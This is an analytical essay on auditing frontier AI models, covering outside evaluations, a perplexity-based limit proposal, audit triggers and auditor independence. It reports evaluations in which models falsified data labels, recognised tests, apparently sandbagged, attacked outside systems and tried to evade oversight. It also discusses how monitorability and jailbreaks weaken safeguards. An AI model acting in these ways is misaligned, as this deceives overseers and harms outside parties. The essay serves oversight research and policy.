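The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessments. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its argument from evidence to conclusion. They can examine the same safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. They can also provide expertise or staff the developer lacks, for instance in classified subjects.

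Confirmation comes closest to an audit. The Forum suggests that assessors who repeat tests concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They often find errors in the test software, biased scoring, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords the question. OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the tests wrongly, the kind of mistake that repetition is good at catching. The Forum also warns that repetition takes a lot of time and computing power and may expose secrets, and that the same model can give different answers to the same question.

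The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work, and that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. The developers are its members, so it is not neutral about who should be in charge. Still, it gives a good reason for its view, which is that internal teams know their systems far better than outside assessors can.

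The tests of Astra show how much test conditions matter. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version, and could read the chain of thought at high volume for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of all samples that it was probably in a test. Given this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, and OpenAI included that conclusion in the card.

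The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. After a small change to the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A company that tested only the more explicit version could therefore have truthfully reported almost no attacks.

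Outside testers can also disagree with the developer and with each other. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's less demanding tests of biological knowledge showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The tests may instead have measured different skills. Developers normally choose their outside testers, and if OpenAI had engaged only one of these two, readers would have got a misleadingly simple answer.

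### The perplexity figures of November 2026

On 22 November OpenAI published numbers that AI companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5.

The score is log-perplexity. Researchers take a text that the model has not seen, look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

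log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
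|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI gave open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

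Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on perplexity, and that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor models better, for example through a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal gives no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify that a company had met the conditions.

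One technical objection is that per-token scores depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another's cuts it into 200. Two equally good models give the whole file the same probability, so their total scores are equal, say 200. But the first model scores 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8 per token and the second scores 200 ÷ 200 = 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead would remove this difference. The problem may affect even OpenAI's own series, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this.

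Scores also depend on the text used for the test. OpenAI used its own internal code, which other companies can't normally obtain, and thezvi reports that the sample was small. Microsoft got permission to use the code and published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies share a tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this a special case and suggested the per-byte measure for wider use.

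I find the omission of later training more serious, though Pachocki concedes it, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

 

By thezvi's reading of the graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are nearly three years apart and the whole shift to reasoning models happened between them. A company close to an agreed limit could therefore make its model more capable through later training without changing its score. Google DeepMind researchers have also pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

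The publication includes an internal model that OpenAI had not released, so it gave the public an earlier sign of model changes than any system card would have. OpenAI's November monitorability study links better pretraining to more capability without a chain of thought, so outsiders can also take a falling score as a warning that monitoring may get harder. But the score combines the effects of architecture, data and computing power.

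Anthropic has published less that outsiders could use for this purpose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no perplexity figures from rival labs when OpenAI published its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on the industry to "pace the frontier", but the company's stock-market listing documents state that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers tests of capability to perplexity but has not named a concrete metric, while allowing that securities law may make it risky for the company to publish new figures before its quiet period ends on 14 December. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held the top two places in one ranking of models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings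 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main models. Their index covers 15 areas in three groups: what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model's characteristics; and what happens after release. It rates only disclosure, so a company with a dangerous model could score well by describing it fully.

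The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the third and newest edition, for 2025, which is close to the 2023 average of 37. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The fall probably exaggerates how much less companies disclose, because the researchers added new criteria and rated several companies, including xAI, for the first time.

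The scores for individual items are more informative than the average. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI had written that the data for two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, included material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. The researchers evidently did not accept these broad categories as an explanation of its methods. A year later, OpenAI did not list even these categories in the training section of Astra's card.

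### What self-assessment does well

A developer can test a model during training, with access to every internal record, and act on the result the same day. No outsider could have matched the speed of OpenAI's August announcement about cyber capabilities. Apollo had three days with Astra, which would barely be enough time to learn how the company's systems work.

Developers also publish damaging facts that no outsider could have demanded. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the live systems of real organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. An outsider could hardly have done that search without Anthropic's records. The Next Web also credits OpenAI with admitting at launch that its new model sometimes tries to evade oversight.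 In September OpenAI released figures on how heavily its researchers use coding agents, and it thinks publishing such figures should eventually be mandatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

An audit regime that made companies publish less, for fear of contradicting an auditor later, would be a real loss.

### Choice of tests, timing and wording

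However, a company can stop being candid whenever candour would hurt its interests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its 2026 safety index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments.

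A developer that picks its own tests can also miss a problem in good faith. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi wrote that he was not confident OpenAI's tests would have caught new dangers in that model, and proposed that every lab run all the tests that any lab runs. This would make results comparable and stop a company from quietly dropping a test its new model does badly on. It would not catch problems that no lab has thought to test for.

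Timing also favors the company, because journalists and customers read a system card at launch. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI recorded both edits in a public change log, which is better than editing silently, but it had already launched the model with the less cautious account.

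On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it edited a passage about AI self-improvement in the system card. In thezvi's paraphrase, the meaning changed from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". OpenAI may have had a good reason for the edit. An auditor who had seen the test results and both drafts could judge whether it did, but the public has only the final text.

Companies sometimes update a published assessment when a product changes. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about dots, a new kind of always-on agent that runs on the model. But whether the change deserved an appendix was OpenAI's decision. An independent auditor can instead state in the audit which facts about the system must stay true for its conclusions to hold.

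| | Who chooses the question | Who sees the raw evidence | Who controls publication | Does a later change reopen the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The developer | The developer | The developer | If the developer's own policy or judgement calls for it |
| Public disclosure | The developer, or a law that lists topics | The developer; readers get a summary | The developer, within any legal duty | If the developer updates the document or a law requires it |
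| Commissioned testing | The developer and tester, within the time and access the developer grants | The tester, for its own tests; the developer holds the rest | Depends on the contract; often the developer prints a summary | If the developer commissions another test |
| Independent audit | The auditor, from a stated standard or the developer's claims | The auditor, including non-public material | The auditor, subject to agreed redactions | If the change breaks a condition stated in the audit and the auditor learns of it |

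## Deciding which changes need an audit

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and edited Grok's system prompt, directing the bot to give a particular answer on a political topic. The edit did not change the model's weights, so an auditor who examined only new models would have had no reason to review it.

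Auditing every change would not work either. Brundage and colleagues list changes that developers often make without giving outsiders early access, such as further training, adjustments that make a model cheaper to run, and new ways of coordinating several copies of a model in one product. If each of these had to wait weeks for an auditor, developers would delay ordinary repairs, including repairs to safeguards. An audit regime therefore needs triggers, which are rules set in advance that determine which changes an auditor examines. A trigger can depend on a change's size, type, or effect on test results, or on whether something has happened since the last audit.

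### Size

European law contains the clearest rule in AI based on the size of a change. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. When another company trains the model further, the European Commission (2025) treats that company as a new provider only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indication of such a change is that the second company used training compute (the amount of arithmetic done in training) "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

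If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, for example, the second company becomes a provider once it uses more than 10²⁵ of its own. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's thresholds instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

Developers know the size of a training run before it begins, because they have to reserve the computers. A compute threshold can therefore give earlier warning than any test result. The European Commission relies on this advance knowledge elsewhere in the same guidelines, where it expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations.

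However, the one-third rule would never apply to OpenAI changing its own model. The European Commission counts everything the original provider does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training by the provider never creates a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, also says that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. The original provider must still keep assessing the model's risks.

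A size trigger also misses every change that needs no training, such as Grok's prompt edit, a new tool or a weaker filter. Even for changes that involve training, compute has become a worse guide to capability. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules for frontier AI relied on pretraining compute, and that reinforcement learning and the compute used while a model runs have since become more important.

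A developer could stay under a size threshold by splitting a modification that needs 40% of the original compute into four that need 10% each, unless the rule counts them together. It could also train on a stronger model's answers, which often achieves the same improvement with less compute.

### Type

A type trigger requires an audit for certain kinds of changes, regardless of their effect. For architecture, it could cover any change to how information flows between layers, including how many times a layer runs. This would catch a looped model at the design stage, before the developer had spent much money on it.

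The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report must describe the model's architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from the company's other models. It must also cover material changes in the "systemic risk landscape", such as novel architectures that materially improve efficiency or capabilities, or cases where "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". A signatory that releases a looped model would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office about the loop. The public would not necessarily be told, and a new architecture does not by itself lead to an outside audit.

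A rule that requires an audit whenever a model's architecture changes will miss changes to data, prompts and tools. It will also require audits for many harmless changes, since engineers rearrange layers to save memory or time. And developers can exploit the rule's definitions. One developer might make a loop run more times and call this a setting rather than an architecture change. Another might leave each model's layers alone but have the surrounding software pass information from one model to another as lists of numbers that people can't read.

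American regulation of medical devices uses types in the opposite way, to identify changes that do *not* need a new review. The maker of a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared must normally make a new submission before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Since December 2022, the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The maker needs no new submission for a change that is "consistent with" the plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

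Take a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from more types of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan.

This approach would suit routine fine-tuning of a language model. It also handles new kinds of change well, because any change not listed in the plan needs review by default, and a developer can't avoid review by inventing a new name for a change. Its weakness is that the plan could be worded too broadly. A developer would want to list something like "improvements to reasoning", and whoever approves the plan has to reject entries that broad.

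### Measured effect

An auditor could ignore the cause of a change and look only at the system's behavior. The developer would run the same tests before and after the change, and the auditor would step in if any result differed by more than an agreed margin.

The EU Code uses a version of this to decide when a company can do without outside evaluators. Signatories must normally engage them, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

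- The company does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
- Scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the company may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

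The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, unless it reached the market before the Code's publication. This stops a company from comparing each update only with the one before it. If ten updates in a row each raise a dangerous capability by two points, each change looks small, but the tenth model is 20 points above the assessed model.

Setting the margin is harder than it sounds. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the old model misbehaves in 10% of them. Even if nothing has changed, the difference between two runs has a standard error of

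√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

A margin of about four points gives a false alarm in roughly one comparison in 20. With 100 such tests, each update would produce about five false alarms. A wider margin reduces false alarms but misses more real changes.

Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a 500-task test has about a 5% chance of showing it. If an update triples the rate, the chance rises only to about 14%, so the test will most likely show zero cases both before and after. An update can also change which questions a model gets right without changing its average score, which the tester would notice only by comparing individual answers.

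A measured-effect trigger can detect any kind of change, if someone thinks of the right test and runs it on the system people use. Standard capability tests would have shown nothing wrong with Grok on 14 May. This is also the easiest trigger for a developer to avoid, because the developer can choose the tests or train the model on similar tasks. The result comes only after training, when the developer has already paid for the model and wants to release it.

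Nuclear and aviation regulators also classify changes by their effect, but they rely more on engineering analysis than on a score. Under the US rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a nuclear plant may make a change without prior approval unless it alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Several criteria concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and malfunctions already analysed in the plant's safety report. Another applies if the change would "create a possibility for an accident of a different type than any previously evaluated", and another covers "a departure from a method of evaluation" on which the safety analysis relies.

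The last two would be useful in AI. An operator can't excuse a new type of accident by arguing that existing risks have barely changed. A loop can make an existing evaluation method less reliable even if the developer keeps using it, so an AI rule should cover changes that weaken a test as well as changes to the test itself.

In American aircraft certification, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics "or other characteristics affecting the airworthiness of the product". All other changes are major, apart from a few special categories such as changes that affect noise. A manufacturer can have a minor change approved by a simplified method, without first sending its supporting data to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For a major change, it must submit the data and show that the aircraft still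 complies with the rules. The definition's broad final phrase covers effects that nobody thought to list, so a manufacturer cannot call a change minor just because its effect isn't named.

### Events

Some reasons for a new audit have nothing to do with what the developer changed. The EU Code requires a company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

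- One of the conditions that the company itself had listed as defeating its justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for example because the company trained it further, gave it new tools or let it use more computing power when it runs.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
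- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because its tests did not reflect real use.

The second example is really a measured-effect trigger. If a deliberate change makes the update necessary, the company must complete a full risk assessment before putting the change on the market. The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

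The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Event triggers catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Grok's users, for example, found the prompt edit within hours. But an incident trigger comes too late for the first people harmed, and it misses harm that nobody traces back to a model. A developer could also avoid an audit by describing an incident as an ordinary bug, or by deciding that a change in use was not "material". Even a developer acting in good faith can struggle to recognise a new use when the system's original purpose was unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*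 (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems, and of agents that act on a user's behalf, can be difficult to discern.

### Who classifies the change

All of these rules leave the first classification to the company that makes the change. They differ in what an outsider can check afterwards.

| Rule | Test | Who classifies first | How others can find a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
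| EU one-third rule | Compute "greater than a third" of the original | The company modifying the model | The AI Office compares the claim with compute figures |
| EU Code | Justification "materially undermined" | The developer | The AI Office reads Model Reports and incident reports |
| FDA change plans | Change "consistent with" the approved plan | The device maker | FDA inspections and reports of malfunctions |
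| US nuclear rule | "More than a minimal increase", or another of the criteria | The plant operator | Inspectors check the operator's written evaluations |
| US aircraft rule | "No appreciable effect" on airworthiness | The manufacturer, often through staff whom the FAA has authorised | FAA oversight and failures in service |

The nuclear rule produces the best record of decisions. When an operator decides that a change needs no approval, it must record its reasons, and it must send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months. An inspector can therefore challenge a specific argument in the operator's reasoning years later.

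Even so, inspectors can miss problems. Southern California Edison relied on this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The regulator's inspector general later found that inspectors had missed opportunities to identify weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

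After FAA staff first considered MCAS, software that could push down the nose of the 737 MAX, Boeing made it more powerful. Key FAA staff did not learn how much the software had changed. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

An AI auditor could reclassify a random sample of the changes a developer classified as minor. Suppose the developer makes 400 such changes in a year and has misclassified four. If the auditor checks 40, the chance of finding at least one of the four is about 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Checking 100 raises it to about 68%. The auditor can improve the sample by drawing more heavily from changes to safeguards and tools, where a misclassification would matter most.

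This works only if the list of changes is complete. Developers' software normally records each edit to code and prompts automatically, so the auditor can compare those records with the list. Outsiders can also run automated checks. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early project that looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a model behind a public interface. A change in the fingerprint may show that something changed, but the auditor still has to find out what.

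### Audit findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose attaching validity conditions to every audit finding. These are facts about the system that must stay true for the finding to hold, such as the model's version, the configuration of its safeguards or the way customers access it. The auditor would also state in advance what counts as a material change. If a condition fails, the finding would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower one until someone reviews it. Findings could also expire after a fixed time.

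Some facts need checking more often than others. Under the proposal, auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would prompt a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the system's configuration and its behaviour through the public interface. Companies would tell the auditor about planned changes.

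European law already has a similar rule. A company whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. If the European Commission agrees, the company must notify it again after "a substantial change in any of the facts" behind the decision, and the Commission can then reverse that decision. The EU Code also makes companies list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. In an audit, the auditor would write this list instead of the developer.

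The advantage of validity conditions is that the reasoning behind a finding determines which changes trigger a new audit. If an auditor concluded that a model was safe enough because monitors could read its chain of thought, the auditor could specify a maximum serial depth in the finding. The finding would then stop being valid if extra passes through a loop took the model over that maximum. A finding about the security of the company's offices would be unaffected.

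The conditions under which an audit finding remains valid are hard to write. If a finding requires the system prompt to stay exactly the same, it might lapse every week over a corrected typo, and customers would learn to ignore the warnings. If it requires only that the prompt contain nothing harmful, someone has to judge every edit. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes, but say there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. Financial auditors, by contrast, have established thresholds for what counts as material.

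### Five changes under a two-stage rule

A two-stage rule can combine these ideas. In the first stage, notification, the developer files a short notice with the auditor before a change reaches users or goes into wide use inside the company. The notice covers what changed, who approved it, how much training compute it took, how the system scored on agreed tests and which validity conditions the change affects. For a new architecture or a large pretraining run, the developer also files a notice before training starts. For a prompt edit, software can file the notice in seconds.

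In the second stage, the auditor audits a change if any of the four triggers fires or a validity condition fails, and examines only the findings that the change could affect. The auditor also checks a random sample of the other notices. In this example, the size trigger uses Europe's one-third figure but applies it to the developer's own changes, which European law does not do.

| Change | Size | Type | Measured effect | Event | Verdict |
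|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt edit like Grok's | No | No | Only if a test covers the topic and someone runs it on the live product | Yes, once users complain | Automatic notice; short audit of who can edit the prompt |
| Routine fine-tune using 1% of the original compute | No | No | Only if a score passes its margin | No | Notice only, unless a score passes its margin |
| Tool that lets the model run commands on a computer with internet access | No | No | Only if the tests include the tool | Yes, as a new use | Notice, then an audit of the tool and its safeguards before release |
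| Loop added to an existing model, using 10% of the original compute | No | Yes | Yes, if the tests measure monitorability and it falls | No | Notice before training; full audit before release |
| New pretraining run with five times the compute and the same architecture | Yes | No | Very likely, but only after training | No | Notice before training; full audit before release |

The prompt edit is a difficult case because a person who bypasses the company's own review will not notify an auditor. The notice has to come from software that monitors the live prompt and raises an alarm if an edit has no approval attached. The auditor would then want to know how one person could change the instructions of a product used by millions of people. Retesting Grok's knowledge of chemistry would be of little use. xAI said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up round-the-clock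 monitoring and publish Grok's prompts. Publication lets anyone check the wording, provided the company is running the prompt it published.

The rule is most likely to misclassify fine-tunes. Most need only a notice, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, also looked routine. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing some of the tests and setting the margins before seeing any results.

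For the tool, the auditor can test the combination before release if the "new use" that triggers an audit is the developer's decision to offer the tool. The audit starts after release if the trigger is instead the first customer connecting the model to something important.

Only the type trigger is certain to require an audit of the loop. The 10% of extra training is well under the size threshold, and ordinary capability tests might show only a modest improvement. A monitorability test could show much more, but only after the developer had trained the model. If Astra does loop its layers, an auditor working under this rule would have read about the design before OpenAI trained the model, and could have asked for the planned depth while it was still easy to change.

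## Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor reviewing a planned loop must understand how it would affect the model's serial depth and be willing to tell the developer if the plan is bad. Few people outside the AI companies have that knowledge. How frank an auditor can be depends largely on who picks and pays them.

### The candidates

The outsiders with the most experience of frontier models work at small research groups, mostly nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Transluce, another nonprofit, has agreed to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

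METR has already used information about architecture in an assessment. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of them could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. Six months later, outsiders asked almost the same question about Astra. METR's finding describes the models of early 2026, so it can't answer the question about Astra, but it shows that a nonprofit can reach a conclusion about architecture if the companies give it the facts.

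But these groups have no legal power to demand information. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators also often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Independent auditors have more money than they used to. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced about $38 million from a group of philanthropists for a joint project with METR. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). But METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff and lists 27 of them as technical staff, not counting its leadership. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes an arrangement that uses six people at one company. Six companies signed a White House accord in September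 that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. A team of six at each would take 36 people, more than the technical staff METR lists.

Commercial firms can grow faster. Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million of funding in August. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, so it is well suited to examining an unusual architecture. Accenture, a large consulting company, is placing staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, inside Anthropic. Accounting firms know how to check records and interview staff, but few of their employees could judge a claim about serial depth.

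The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are backed by governments, but they too depend on companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, for example, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards on every kind of request they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version.

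The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over the largest models, and it pays METR under contract for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks.

| | Research groups | Commercial firms | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of model internals | Deep but narrow, with each group covering a few risks | Deep at Goodfire; accounting firms know more about procedures than models | Strong in testing, especially of cyber attacks and safeguards |
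| Legal power | None | None | None under the voluntary agreements |
| Staff and money | METR: under 50 staff, $71 million in commitments | Vals AI: about 30 staff, $40 million; Accenture can draw on a far larger workforce | Public budgets |
| Pressure from companies | They need access and free computing | They need contracts, and may sell the company other services | They need the company's cooperation |
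| Pressure from governments | Some, where a government gives grants | Some, where a government is a customer | Direct, through budgets and appointments |

A government could press its institute to be lenient or harsh. A president who wants the industry to grow may want the institute to stay quiet, while one in a dispute with a company may want a damaging report. METR is also somewhat exposed to government pressure because the UK institute is one of its funders.

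### When the company picks and pays

A developer that chooses its own auditor can put pressure on auditors without bribing them. If one auditor has a reputation for delaying releases and another has never found a serious problem, the developer can hire the second, and the first will notice that its reputation lost it the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?"

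Accenture's position at Anthropic is the clearest current example of a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have a separate business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Nobody has produced evidence that Accenture softened a finding. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

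Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An assessor has some reason to please a client that might buy it, but Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests its owners care about more than money.

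METR takes no payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a lot of free computing from the companies, and its research benefits from access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". An auditor that will need a company's help again is under some pressure even if the company doesn't pay it.

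### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether payment affects what auditors report comes from polluting factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the regulator a report.

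The system already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper work at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

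The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
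- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

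Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the final audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping those plants' readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

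Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants responded to truthful audits where a bad reading was likely to bring severe punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

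In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across Gujarat, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the draw. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, says this happened partly because the state's courts had long monitored industrial pollution and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working.

The incentive problem carries over to AI better than the solution does. Engineers who sample the same drain should get about the same number, but competent evaluators can honestly disagree about a model, as Sequitur Research and SecureBio did about GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology. A bonus for agreeing with a second opinion might therefore penalize the better auditor. A second auditor can still check some parts of an AI audit, including the number of times a loop runs, the score on a fixed test, and whether the company ran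 a test on the date it claims.

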